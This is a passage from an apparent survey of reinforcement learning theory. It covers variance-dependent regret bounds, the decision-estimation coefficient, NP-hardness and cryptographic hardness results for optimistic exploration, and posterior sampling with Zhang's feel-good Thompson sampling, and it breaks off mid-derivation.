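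Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, turn this effect into a regret bound for optimistic planning over a likelihood set, without changing the algorithm. They assume total reward at most 1 and the same transitions at every step. With $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}$ for the variance of the total reward under policy $\pi$, and $\Lambda=\log(KH|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)\log(KH)$, the regret is at most of order

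$$\sqrt{d\,\Lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^k}}\;+\;d\,\Lambda.$$

Here $d$ is an eluder dimension for the squared Hellinger distances between the candidate models and the true model. The bound is "second-order" because it depends on variances. It is also nearly horizon-free, since $H$ appears only inside logarithms (and possibly in $d$).

The proof uses the fact that the means of two distributions on $[0,1]$ differ by at most $8\sqrt{vu}+20u$, where $v$ is the variance of the first distribution and $u$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the two. Wang and colleagues apply this bound to the value of the next state at every step and sum the results using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The distances $u$ sum to order $d\Lambda$, excluding a small number of episodes that the proof handles separately.

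The variances of the next-state values, summed over an episode, have expectation $\mathrm{Var}_\pi$, which is at most 1/4 regardless of the episode's length. A cruder argument would multiply the largest possible value by the distance at each step, which would introduce a factor of $H$. However, the inequality involves the optimistic model's value function, and most of the technical work goes into replacing it with the true value function.

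With all constants set to 1, $d=20$, $H=10$, a million models and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the average regret per episode is:

| Variance of the total reward | $K=10^6$ | $K=10^8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the maximum) | 0.062 | 0.0064 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.0014 |
| 0 (deterministic) | 0.011 | 0.00016 |

In a deterministic environment, regret grows only polylogarithmically with $K$, even if the agent doesn't know in advance that the environment is deterministic. The benefit is modest at a million episodes, where the second term of the bound is still large, but grows to about fortyfold at a hundred million.

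The variance of a reward between 0 and 1 is at most its mean, so the bound is also smaller when even the best policy earns little. The bound is not optimal for tabular MDPs, where Wang and colleagues obtain a leading term of order $S^{1.5}A\sqrt{\sum_k\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^k}}$, which can exceed the optimal rate by a factor of $S\sqrt{A}$.

### Estimation-to-Decisions

Optimism can also explore badly, as in the earlier example where ten actions reveal the best of 1,024 others but never look attractive themselves. Estimation-to-Decisions, which Foster and colleagues proposed in 2021 and refined in 2023, uses neither optimism nor a confidence set. In each episode it forms a single reference model $\hat M$, for instance the average of all candidates weighted by their likelihood. It then draws a policy from the distribution $p$ that solves

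$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\hat M)=\min_{p}\;\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\Big[V_M^\star-V_M^\pi-\gamma\,\mathrm{hel}^2\big(M^\pi,\hat M^\pi\big)\Big].$$

The first two terms are the regret of $\pi$ if $M$ is the true model. The last term measures how well an episode of $\pi$ distinguishes $M$ from the reference model $\hat M$. The value is small if, for every model, $p$ either earns nearly the best reward or produces data that would distinguish that model from $\hat M$. A confidence set excludes a model once it fits the data too poorly, while the maximum here includes every model, with a penalty that depends on its distance from $\hat M$.

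The decision-estimation coefficient $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ is the largest value of this problem over all reference models. It leads to a short regret proof. The true model is one of those in the maximum, so the expected regret of an episode is at most $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected squared Hellinger distance between $M^\star$ and $\hat M$ under the chosen policy. For the likelihood-weighted average, these distances add up to at most $\frac12\log|\mathcal{M}|$ in expectation over all episodes. Hence

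$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}(K)]\le K\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma+\frac{\gamma}{2}\log|\mathcal{M}|.$$

If $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma\le d/\gamma$, the best choice of $\gamma$ gives $\sqrt{2dK\log|\mathcal{M}|}$.

In the example with the ten revealing actions, suppose their rewards are noiseless and the reference is one of the candidates. Let $p$ play each revealing action with probability $q$ and otherwise play the best action under the reference. Exploration adds at most $20q$ to the regret per episode, because each revealing action has regret at most 2. A model with a different best action disagrees with the reference on at least one revealing action, so its penalty is at least $\gamma q$. For $\gamma=1000$, a $q$ slightly above 0.001 makes this penalty larger than the regret, and the value is only about 0.02.

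The coefficient also limits every other algorithm. The lower bound replaces the penalty by a constraint:

$$\mathrm{dec}^{c}_\epsilon(\hat M)=\min_p\max_M\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\big[V_M^\star-V_M^\pi\big]\;:\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\big[\mathrm{hel}^2(M^\pi,\hat M^\pi)\big]\le\epsilon^2\Big\},$$

where $M$ ranges over the class and the reference itself. Write $\mathrm{dec}^{c}_\epsilon$ for its largest value over references. Under mild conditions and up to logarithmic factors, every algorithm has regret of at least order $K\,\mathrm{dec}^{c}_\epsilon$ on some model, with $\epsilon^2$ about $1/K$. The upper bound has the same form with $\epsilon^2$ about $\log|\mathcal{M}|/K$. Foster and Rakhlin accordingly describe the upper bounds as optimal up to the cost of estimation.

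If the coefficient is proportional to $\epsilon$, the two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{M}|}$, which is about 3.7 for a million models but can be much larger for rich classes. Which bound is tight depends on the problem. For a single choice among $A$ unrelated actions, the lower bound is $\sqrt{AK}$, which is achievable, while the upper bound is $A\sqrt K$. For linear rewards over a unit ball in $d$ dimensions, the bounds are $\sqrt{dK}$ and $d\sqrt K$, and no algorithm can beat the upper bound.

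### A model-free decision-estimation coefficient

The cost $\log|\mathcal{M}|$ pays for telling all models apart, but models with the same $Q^\star$ have the same optimal policy. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, therefore group the models by their $Q^\star$ and keep a distribution $\rho$ over the groups $\phi$. In each episode they solve

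$$\min_p\max_\nu\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p,\,M\sim\nu}\Big[V_M^\star-V_M^\pi-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim M^\pi}\mathrm{KL}\big(\nu(\cdot\mid\pi,o),\rho\big)-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\rho}\bar D^\pi(\phi\,\|\,M)\Big],$$

where $\nu$ is a distribution over models and $\nu(\cdot\mid\pi,o)$ is its posterior over groups after the agent observes episode $o$. The KL term measures how far that posterior is from $\rho$. The term $\bar D$ measures the Bellman errors that the value function of group $\phi$ would show if $M$ were the true model. An earlier model-free coefficient used only $\bar D$ and relied on optimism to explore. The new one is never larger, apart from an additive $\eta$, and in one example with three actions it reduces regret from order $\sqrt K$ to at most 1.

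For complete classes with Bellman eluder dimension $d$ and total reward at most 1, the regret is of order $H\sqrt{dK}\log|\Phi|$, where $|\Phi|$ is the number of groups. This is the first method based on the coefficient to match GOLF's $\sqrt K$ rate in this setting, but its dependence on the class size is worse by a factor of $\sqrt{\log|\Phi|}$.

Without completeness, Liu, Wei and Zimmert improve the rate from $K^{3/4}$ to $K^{2/3}$ by better estimating the squared average Bellman error. Squaring the average of a noisy batch overestimates the true square, so they split the batch in two and multiply the averages of the halves. Their results also cover environments where rewards change arbitrarily between episodes while transitions stay fixed. They describe the tradeoff between estimation and exploration, and the gap between upper and lower bounds, as largely unsolved.

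### Optimistic planning and the min-max problem

Neither way of choosing a policy has an efficient algorithm for general model classes. Planning in a known model can work backwards from the last step, but optimistic planning must also choose a model, and it must use the same one at every step. Suppose the agent has to pass two gates, which open independently with probabilities $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, and the confidence set allows every $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The most optimistic model has $\theta=1/2$, which gives a probability of 1/4 of passing both gates. Working backwards and picking the best $\theta$ at each gate separately gives a probability of 1. Ayoub and colleagues mention this relaxation as one way to make planning tractable. Its predictions remain optimistic but can be far too high.

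Estimation-to-Decisions solves a min-max problem over distributions on policies. With ten states, two actions and twenty steps, there are $2^{200}$ deterministic policies, and computing the inner maximum requires searching the whole model class. The model-free version is model-free only in the sense that its regret bound does not depend on the number of models. Its inner maximum still ranges over distributions on models.

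## Why optimistic search over a confidence set is computationally hard

GOLF begins each episode by searching the candidate value functions that fit the data for the one with the highest predicted return. This search is hard for three separate reasons: the confidence set is defined by constraints rather than listed explicitly, it is not convex, and the constraints link a candidate's values at every step to one another and to its policy.

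### Constraints, convexity and coupling

Checking a single candidate takes $H$ regressions, one per step, so it is easy if regression is easy. But a failed check gives little guidance on which candidate to try next, because the next candidate needs $H$ regressions of its own.

Many constrained searches are tractable because the set of solutions is convex, meaning that the average of any two solutions is also a solution. An algorithm can then improve a solution in small steps without getting stuck. Confidence sets built from Bellman errors lack this property. Suppose an action gives no reward and always leads to state $s'$, where the agent has two actions. Candidates $f$ and $g$ both assign this action the value 1, but at $s'$ $f$ assigns the values $(1,0)$ and $g$ assigns $(0,1)$. Both satisfy the Bellman equation because each assigns the better action at $s'$ a value of 1. Their average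 still assigns 1 to the action leading to $s'$ but $(0.5,0.5)$ at $s'$, so its Bellman error is 0.5. With $\beta=2$ and a complete class, $f$ and $g$ pass GOLF's test at this step regardless of how much data is collected, while their average fails after nine visits.

The maximum over next actions causes the problem. If the candidates are linear and we fix which action is best at each next state in the data, the constraints become convex. But we would have to repeat the search for every pattern of best actions. With two actions and 1,000 observed next states, there are $2^{1000}$ patterns. A linear function of ten features can produce at most about $5\times10^{21}$ of them, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features.

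Planning in a known MDP involves the same maximum, yet linear programming can solve it. The program minimises $V_1(s_1)$ subject to

$$V_h(s)\ge r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big]\quad\text{for all }h,s,a.$$

These constraints are linear, and minimising the start value subject to them gives its true optimum. An optimistic learner maximises instead, so it needs the opposite constraint, that a value is at most the reward plus the best next value. In the example, $f$ and $g$ satisfy this constraint, but their average violates it.

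The third obstacle is that the constraints couple the steps. The predicted return depends only on $f_1$, but the data constrain $f_1$ only relative to $f_2$, $f_2$ only relative to $f_3$, and so on. A candidate can often predict a higher return only by assigning higher values at a later step where data are scarce. If the class shares parameters between states, raising those values also changes the values elsewhere. OLIVE adds another dependence because it tests each candidate on the actions that the candidate's own policy would take, so changing the values can change the policy and therefore which data the test uses.

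None of this proves that the search is hard, since some non-convex problems have fast algorithms. A proof requires a definition of efficient computation.

### The oracle model

For many classes, including neural networks, even regression has no known polynomial-time algorithm that works in every case. Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, therefore ask how hard exploration is if such problems count as solved. In their oracle model, an algorithm has access to its function classes only through subroutines called oracles. They consider a class $\mathcal{G}$ of functions that give the value of a state, a class $\Pi$ of policies, and three oracles:

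- **Cost-sensitive classification** takes a list of states with a cost for each action, and returns a policy in $\Pi$ whose average cost is close to the lowest possible.
- **Linear programming** maximises a weighted sum of values $g(x_1),\dots,g(x_n)$ over $g\in\mathcal{G}$, subject to limits on other weighted sums of this kind.
- **Least squares** returns the function in $\mathcal{G}$ that best fits a list of states and target values.

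An algorithm is oracle-efficient here if it uses polynomially many basic operations and calls to these three oracles. Practitioners have good heuristics for all three problems, even where they are hard in the worst case. For instance, cost-sensitive classification is NP-hard in general, but it reduces to ordinary binary classification.

OLIVE's search looks close to what these oracles can do. It chooses a value function and a policy together by solving

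$$\max_{g\in\mathcal{G},\,\pi\in\Pi}\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{D_0}[g(x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big|\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{D_i}\big[A\,\mathbf{1}\{a=\pi(x)\}\big(g(x)-r-g(x')\big)\big]\Big|\le\phi\;\text{ for all }i.$$

Here $D_0$ contains start states, and each $D_i$ contains transitions from an earlier round, with actions chosen uniformly at random. The indicator selects the transitions where $\pi$ would choose the action taken, the factor $A$ corrects for how rarely this happens, and $\phi$ is a tolerance. For a fixed policy, the objective and constraints are linear in $g$, so a linear programming oracle solves the problem directly. When the policy is also a variable, the constraints contain products of the two unknowns, $\pi$ and $g$.

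### OLIVE's search is NP-hard in tabular MDPs

Dann and colleagues prove that this joint problem is NP-hard even in a tabular MDP with exact expectations and $\phi=0$. They show that an algorithm for OLIVE's search would also solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause has a form such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would imply P = NP, which most complexity theorists believe to be false.

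The reduction turns a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into an MDP with $2n+m+1$ states. Each variable has two final states, "$x_i$ true" and "$x_i$ false", one of which pays a reward of 1 and the other 0. Each clause has a state with seven actions, one for each way of making at least one of its three parts true. An action leads to the three matching variable states with probability 1/3 each. In the clause above, making the first two parts true and the third false leads to "$x_1$ true", "$x_2$ false" or "$x_3$ false". From the start state, the agent has three kinds of action:

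- It can test a variable, which leads to one of the variable's two states with equal probability.
- It can test a clause, which leads to that clause's state at a small cost.
- It can choose "solve", which leads to a random clause state at no cost.

After $n+m+1$ rounds, OLIVE can have collected a set of constraints that hold whichever variable states give the reward. The values of each variable's two states must sum to 1. The value of each clause state must equal the average of the three states that its chosen action reaches, and the value of the start state must be consistent with its chosen action. OLIVE then searches for a candidate that satisfies these constraints and predicts the highest return.

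If the formula has a satisfying assignment, some candidate predicts a return of 1. This candidate gives value 1 to the variable states that agree with the assignment, and picks "solve" at the start and the matching action at each clause. Conversely, a candidate can predict 1 only through "solve", because testing a variable is worth 1/2 and testing a clause carries a penalty. Every clause state must then have value 1, and so must all three variable states reached by the action chosen there. The values of a variable's two states sum to 1, so they cannot both be 1, and the values therefore define a consistent assignment that satisfies every clause. Thus the highest predicted return is 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

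The proof uses a gap in OLIVE's description, which does not specify which candidate to play when several are equally optimistic, or which step to test when several have large errors. Dann and colleagues make these choices so that they produce the hard constraints. Other tie-breaking rules might avoid this instance, but nobody has shown that some rule avoids all hard instances.

All three oracles run in polynomial time in a tabular MDP. For classification, we add up the costs of each action in each state and choose the action with the lowest total. For least squares, we average the targets in each state. The third oracle becomes a linear program with one variable per state. If OLIVE could run with polynomially many oracle calls, it would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Assuming P ≠ NP, OLIVE cannot be made efficient with these oracles or with any others that run in polynomial time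 on tabular classes.

This hardness is specific to OLIVE and is not inherent in the learning problem. Optimistic Q-learning and UCBVI solve tabular MDPs in polynomial time, and the MDP in the proof is particularly easy. An agent that tests each variable a handful of times learns which of its two states gives reward, and can then compute the best policy by backward induction. OLIVE has the same data but keeps only the average over the two states, which is 1/2 whichever state gives the reward. It then has to solve the formula to decide what to explore next.

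GOLF squares its errors before averaging, so the construction does not apply to it. In a tabular MDP with exact data and zero tolerance, GOLF's constraints fix the value of each visited state and action separately. We can find the most optimistic candidate by working backwards from the last step and giving every untried action the highest possible value. With noisy data, the radius $\beta$ limits the combined squared error across all states, so this method no longer works.

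### Choosing values and policies separately

OLIVE's search is hard because it optimises values and policies jointly, so one might try alternating between the two. Dann and colleagues do this in VALOR, their algorithm for environments whose hidden states change deterministically. They also give examples of how alternating can fail in more general environments.

Fitted value iteration can fail even when the function class contains the true value function. The algorithm works backwards, fitting the values at each step to the rewards plus the fitted values at the next step. Suppose the first action leads into one of two chains of $H$ states, where the first chain ends in an average reward of $1/2+\varepsilon$ and the second in an average reward of $1/2$. The class contains the true value function and a bad one, which overestimates the second chain by $\varepsilon/2^{h-1}$ at its $h$-th state.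 At the last state this error is so small that noise can make the bad function fit better. If the algorithm chooses it, the target one state earlier is too high by $\varepsilon/2^{H-1}$. The true function is then below the target by the same amount that the bad function is above it, so the two fit equally well and the algorithm may choose the bad function again. The error doubles with each step back and reaches $\varepsilon$ at the first state, which makes the two chains look equally good.

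For $H=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the algorithm loses 0.1 with probability at least 1/4 unless it has more than about $3\times10^{12}$ samples from every state. The class is realizable but not complete; a complete class would also contain the functions that keep the error from doubling.

Average constraints can also stop exploration too early. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 1 and another to a state worth 0. One policy in the class always takes the first action, and the rest choose the two equally often. After the agent plays one of these other policies, the data constrain only the average of the two values, which must be 1/2. A function that assigns 1/2 to both states satisfies this constraint and predicts a return of 1/2 for every policy. If the agent then plays another policy that chooses the actions equally often, the return matches the prediction, so the agent stops without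 finding the policy worth 1.

### Linear optimal values and satisfiability

The results so far leave open whether some other algorithm could explore efficiently. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) addresses this question in a well-studied setting where both $Q^\star$ and $V^\star$ are linear in $d$ known features. As we saw, the Bellman rank is then at most $2d$, so OLIVE needs only polynomially many episodes. Kane and colleagues prove that, unless NP = RP, no randomised algorithm can find a policy within 1/4 of optimal in time polynomial in $d$. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time, where a "yes" is always right and a "no" is wrong with only a small probability. If NP = RP, there would be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, as there would be if P = NP.

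The result holds even with two actions, deterministic transitions and a total reward of at most 1. It also holds if the algorithm can query rewards, transitions and features at any state. An online agent has less access, so the problem is at least as hard for it.

The reduction starts from a formula with $v$ variables and exactly one satisfying assignment, $w^\star$. We describe the version with three actions. A state consists of an assignment $w$ and the number $l$ of steps taken so far, and the agent starts with every variable set to false. In each state, the environment picks the first clause that $w$ violates, and the agent flips one of its three variables. Since $w^\star$ satisfies the clause, it must differ from $w$ in at least one of them, so some action always brings $w$ one step closer to $w^\star$. The episode ends when the agent reaches $w^\star$ or has taken $H$ steps. The agent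 then receives a reward of 1 with probability

$$g(l,w)=\Big(1-\frac{l+\mathrm{dist}(w,w^\star)}{H+v}\Big)^r$$

and otherwise 0, where $\mathrm{dist}$ counts the variables on which two assignments differ.

The best policy moves straight towards $w^\star$. Each step raises $l$ by one and lowers the distance to $w^\star$ by one, so their sum stays the same and the optimal value of a state is $g(l,w)$. If we write true as 1 and false as −1, the distance is $(v-\langle w,w^\star\rangle)/2$, which is linear in $w^\star$, so $g$ is a polynomial of degree $r$ in the entries of $w^\star$. If we treat all products of up to $r$ entries of $w^\star$ as the unknown parameters and their coefficients as the known features, $V^\star$ is linear with $d\le2v^r$ features. Because transitions are deterministic and rewards come only at the end, $Q^\star$ is linear too.

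The reward at the last step depends on $w^\star$, so it could help the agent find $w^\star$. Kane and colleagues choose $H=v^r$ to make this reward too rare to help. With 100 variables and $r=3$, there are at most two million features, and an agent that fails to reach $w^\star$ receives a reward about once in $10^{12}$ episodes, whereas one that goes straight to $w^\star$ receives it with probability above 0.999. In general, the number of features grows like $v^r$, while the chance of a reward without solving the formula is at most $v^{-r^2+r}$. For any running time polynomial in $d$, a large enough constant $r$ makes this chance negligible.

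Someone who wants to solve the formula can therefore simulate the environment without knowing $w^\star$, by always giving reward 0 at the last step. A fast learning algorithm would almost always behave as it would in the real environment, and its policy would lead to the satisfying assignment.

This is called a computational-statistical gap because polynomially many samples are enough but polynomial time is not. In the lower bound of Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), where only $Q^\star$ is linear, even the number of samples is exponential. OLIVE needs only polynomially many episodes here, and apart from searching for the most optimistic candidate, it does little more than collect and average data. If that search ran in polynomial time for this class, the whole algorithm would too. So unless NP = RP, the search cannot be done in polynomial time, whatever the tie-breaking rule.

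### Exponential time and the role of noise

The assumption that NP ≠ RP rules out polynomial time but not, for example, time $d^{\log d}$. For stronger bounds, complexity theorists use the randomised exponential time hypothesis, which is that for some constant $c>0$, no randomised algorithm can solve every 3-SAT instance with $v$ variables in time $2^{cv}$. Under this hypothesis, Kane and colleagues rule out algorithms that run in time $d^{O(\log d/\log\log d)}$. Their construction cannot give a much stronger bound, because after that many episodes the rare rewards at the last step start to reveal $w^\star$.

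In *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) remove this leak by dividing the episode into rounds. Each variable comes up once per round, and the agent must flip variables in violated clauses while there are clauses whose variables have not yet come up. The expected final reward is a product of one factor per round, and each factor falls as the agent flips more variables. Over many rounds, the product becomes exponentially small.

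An exponentially small reward would normally need too many features, but the best policy corrects all remaining errors within the current round and the next, so only two factors of the optimal value depend on $w^\star$, and both are low-degree polynomials. The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a fixed fraction of their clauses violated under every assignment, with each variable appearing in a limited number of clauses. The agent therefore cannot avoid flipping variables by running out of violated clauses early in a round.

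With three actions, coming within 1/8 of optimal then requires time exponential in $\min(d^{1/4},H^{1/4})$, up to logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues also give algorithms whose running time is exponential in roughly $\min(d,\sqrt H)$. If the number of features is at least $H^{\log H}$, the exponent in the lower bound improves to nearly $\sqrt H$. It remains open how the difficulty grows with $d$ when the horizon is only polynomial in $d$.

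Noise in the rewards is essential to the hardness. When the rewards and transitions are both deterministic, a known algorithm solves the problem in time of order $dH$. The construction by Kane and colleagues suggests why. If the agent received the number $g(H,w)$ instead of a random 0 or 1, it could compute the distance between $w$ and $w^\star$ from a single ending. Because this distance is linear in $w^\star$, enough different endings would determine $w^\star$ without any search.

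These theorems rule out polynomial-time algorithms that work whenever $Q^\star$ and $V^\star$ are linear, whether or not the algorithms use confidence sets. The theorems don't apply to settings with more structure, such as linear MDPs, which have polynomial-time algorithms.

### When many policies have linear values

When $Q^\star$ is linear, the value functions of other policies need not be. If $Q^\pi$ is linear for every policy $\pi$, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for agents with a simulator. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, study the case in between, where $Q^\pi$ is linear for every policy in a given set $\Pi$ and the agent aims to do nearly as well as the best policy in $\Pi$.

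Their construction is simpler than the previous ones. The agent sets the $n$ variables of a formula to true or false, one per step, and the final reward is the fraction of clauses that the assignment satisfies. Each policy in $\Pi$ takes the same action in every state of a given step, so it corresponds to one assignment. For such a policy, $Q^\pi$ is linear in about $n^3$ features. In each clause, the state determines the values of the variables already set and the policy determines the rest. Because each clause has three variables, there are only about $n^3$ combinations to track.

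If the formula is satisfiable, the best policy earns 1, and a policy within 0.05 of it satisfies at least 95% of the clauses. Håstad proved in 2001 that guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the maximum is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a policy within 0.05 of the best in $\Pi$, even with a simulator.

In this result, $\Pi$ contains greedy policies, which choose the action with the highest score under some linear function. Karimi and Tan also consider softmax policies, which choose actions at random with probabilities that increase with the score. Under the randomised exponential time hypothesis, learning with softmax policies takes time exponential in $d^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

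The rewards here are deterministic, but the fast algorithm for that case doesn't apply because $Q^\star$ need not be linear. The best way to continue from an arbitrary partial assignment may not match any single policy in $\Pi$. Both results use one set of features to define the policies and another to represent their values. Whether learning stays hard when the two sets must be the same is an open question.

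### A cryptographic separation of exploration from regression

All the hardness proofs above encode a satisfiability problem in the environment. Block MDPs, where a few hidden states produce rich observations, present a more basic difficulty because the agent must learn a decoder that maps observations to hidden states. For many classes of decoders, this supervised learning problem is itself believed to be hard. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) ask whether exploration is hard even when regression is not.

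In the regression problem, the learner sees observations with labels whose mean depends only on the hidden state, and must find a function that predicts this mean. In the exploration problem, there is no reward, and the learner must find a collection of policies that reaches every hidden state about as often as possible. Golowich and colleagues construct block MDPs in which exploration takes longer than regression by a factor larger than any fixed polynomial in the number of hidden states, the number of actions, the horizon and the logarithm of the number of decoders.

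The proof relies on a cryptographic assumption about learning parities with noise. The task is to find a secret string of bits from samples. Each sample consists of a random string $u$ and the parity of the secret's bits at the positions where $u$ has a 1, but the parity is wrong with probability $1/2-\delta$. The assumption is, roughly, that the time needed to find the secret grows faster than any polynomial in $1/\delta$ as the noise rate approaches $1/2$.

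A simplified two-step example shows how exploration increases the noise. The hidden state is a random bit $b$. The agent chooses a bit $a$, and the next hidden state is $b+a$, where $1+1=0$. Each observation contains a random string $u$, the noisy parity of the secret with the hidden bit added to it, and an encrypted copy of the hidden bit that can be read only with the secret. To reach hidden state 0 reliably, the agent has to choose $a=b$, so it must learn to decode $b$.

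In regression, the labels carry information about $b$. If they equal $b$, adding the label to the masked parity cancels $b$ and leaves an ordinary noisy parity. An exploring agent has no labels, so it can cancel $b$ only by adding its action and the two masked parities observed in the same episode. The noise from both observations remains, which raises the error probability to $1/2-2\delta^2$. For $\delta=0.01$, the error probability is 0.4998 instead of 0.49.

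In this example, random actions reach both hidden states half the time, so the example separates regression only from nearly perfect exploration. The full proof uses a longer horizon, over which random actions explore badly.

The separation concerns only exploration without rewards, and regression is easy only on data that some policy in one of these MDPs could generate. A second theorem covers learning with rewards. It assumes that certain pseudorandom permutations cannot be distinguished from random ones in less than exponential time. Under this assumption, there are block MDPs in which any algorithm that uses a regression oracle needs either exponential time or exponentially accurate answers from the oracle. In these MDPs, any two fixed sequences of actions lead to the same distribution over hidden states, so comparing them gives the agent no useful labels. Regression is also hard in this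 construction, so the theorem rules out a reduction to regression but does not show that exploration is harder than regression.

Neither theorem rules out oracles that do more than predict a label from one observation. Rohatgi and Foster (2025) show in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* that regression on pairs of observations is enough for exploration in block MDPs, under a mild condition on the class of decoders.

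### Neural networks and gradient descent

Gradient descent with a polynomial number of steps is a polynomial-time algorithm, so the hardness results for linear optimal values apply to it. If NP ≠ RP, no choice of network, loss or exploration bonus gives a method that trains in polynomial time and succeeds in every environment where $Q^\star$ and $V^\star$ are linear. But the proofs use environments built to encode satisfiability problems, and the theorems do not establish that robotics tasks or video games encode such problems.

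Learning even fairly simple neural networks is hard in the worst case under standard assumptions, yet gradient descent often fits networks well to real data. Because supervised learning is often not the bottleneck in practice, Golowich and colleagues consider it more meaningful to prove that reinforcement learning is harder than regression than to prove only that it is hard. Their theorems imply that being able to solve the prediction problem does not guarantee successful exploration. However, the observations in their environments encrypt the state, unlike ordinary camera images.

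Because gradient descent works well in practice, the oracle model assumes that it finds good minimisers, a belief Rohatgi and Foster call the "basic ansatz". An oracle-efficient algorithm's guarantee holds if gradient descent finds good minimisers for the algorithm's regression problems. This assumption does not cover GOLF's search for the most optimistic function, because that search is not a regression problem.

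One could search for that function by gradient ascent on the predicted return, with a penalty for fitting the data badly, but a failed search would be hard to notice. In regression, a bad fit shows up as a large error on new data. Here, gradient ascent may find a candidate that fits all the data and correctly predicts the return of its own greedy policy, while another candidate that also fits predicts a higher return. If the first candidate's prediction is below $V_1^\star(s_1)$, the agent is no longer optimistic and may play a poor policy indefinitely.

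## Posterior sampling and the difficulty of drawing the sample

Posterior sampling replaces the search for the most optimistic candidate with a random draw. The agent starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the candidates, and reweights it by how well each candidate fits the data to get the posterior. Before each episode, it draws one candidate from the posterior and plays the policy that would be optimal if that candidate were true. With one step per episode, this is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933.

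The agent explores systematically because it commits to one hypothesis for a whole episode. In the earlier example of the twenty-step combination lock, suppose the agent knows that a wrong action ends the episode and considers all $2^{20}$ codes equally likely. It draws a code and follows it until an action fails, which reveals the right action at that step. Every later draw is consistent with what the agent has learned. Each of the twenty first guesses is wrong with probability 1/2, so the agent fails ten times on average before it opens the lock, compared with about a million episodes for random actions.

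*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Russo and Van Roy, 2013) applies posterior sampling to tabular MDPs. The agent draws a complete table of rewards and transition probabilities, then plans in it by working backwards from the last step. If each step's reward is at most 1, the agent's expected regret is at most of order $HS\sqrt{AHK}$, up to logarithmic factors. The computation is fast because, under standard priors, the agent can draw each row of the table separately.

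### Bayesian and worst-case regret

That bound concerns Bayesian regret, the regret averaged over environments drawn from the prior. Averaging shortens the proof because the true model $M^\star$ and the drawn model $M^k$ have the same distribution given the data. The optimal returns under the two models are therefore equal in expectation, so the expected regret of an episode is the expected difference between the optimal return under $M^k$ and the actual return. Proofs for optimistic algorithms bound regret by the same difference, and the rest of the proof can use the eluder dimension, as Osband and Van Roy did in 2014.

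Worst-case regret, the kind GOLF's bound controls, must be small in every environment the class allows. Plain Thompson sampling can fail this test, as Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, shows with two actions and $N$ candidates. All candidates agree that action 1 is worth 0.5. The true candidate values action 2 at 1, and the others value it at 0.4 or less. Under a uniform prior, the agent draws the true candidate with probability $1/N$. Any other draw makes it play action 1, whose reward is no evidence for or against any candidate, so the posterior stays uniform. After $K$ episodes the expected regret is at least

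$$0.5\,K\,(1-1/N)^K.$$

With a million candidates and a million episodes, this is about 184,000. An optimistic agent plays action 2 from the start and has zero regret. The failure barely shows in Bayesian regret, because the prior gives this environment a probability of one in a million, so it adds at most 0.5 to the average.

### The feel-good term and the decoupling proof

Zhang's remedy gives extra weight to candidates that promise high rewards. For one-step problems with state $s_i$ in episode $i$, the feel-good posterior is

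$$p(f\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;p_0(f)\,\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_{i<k}\big(f(s_i,a_i)-r_i\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i<k}\max_a f(s_i,a)\Big),$$

where $p_0$ is the prior, and $\eta$ and $\lambda$ set the importance of fit and optimism. In the example, each episode multiplies the true candidate's weight, relative to the others, by $e^{\lambda/2}$. With $\lambda=0.001$ it outweighs the other 999,999 candidates together after about 28,000 episodes, even if the agent has never drawn it.

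The regret proof starts from an identity. If the agent draws $f$ and plays its favourite action $a_f$, the regret of the episode is

$$\big[f(s,a_f)-f^\star(s,a_f)\big]-\big[\max_af(s,a)-\max_af^\star(s,a)\big],$$

where $f^\star$ is the true reward function. The second bracket measures how optimistic the draw was, which the feel-good term controls. The first bracket is a prediction error, but an awkward one, because the same function makes the prediction and picks the action. It tends to pick an action that it overrates.

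Decoupling separates the two roles. Let $p_a$ be the probability that the agent plays action $a$. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality twice gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big|f(s,a_f)-f^\star(s,a_f)\big|\le\sum_a\sqrt{p_a}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big(f(s,a)-f^\star(s,a)\big)^2}\le\sqrt{A\sum_ap_a\,\mathbb{E}\big(f(s,a)-f^\star(s,a)\big)^2}.$$

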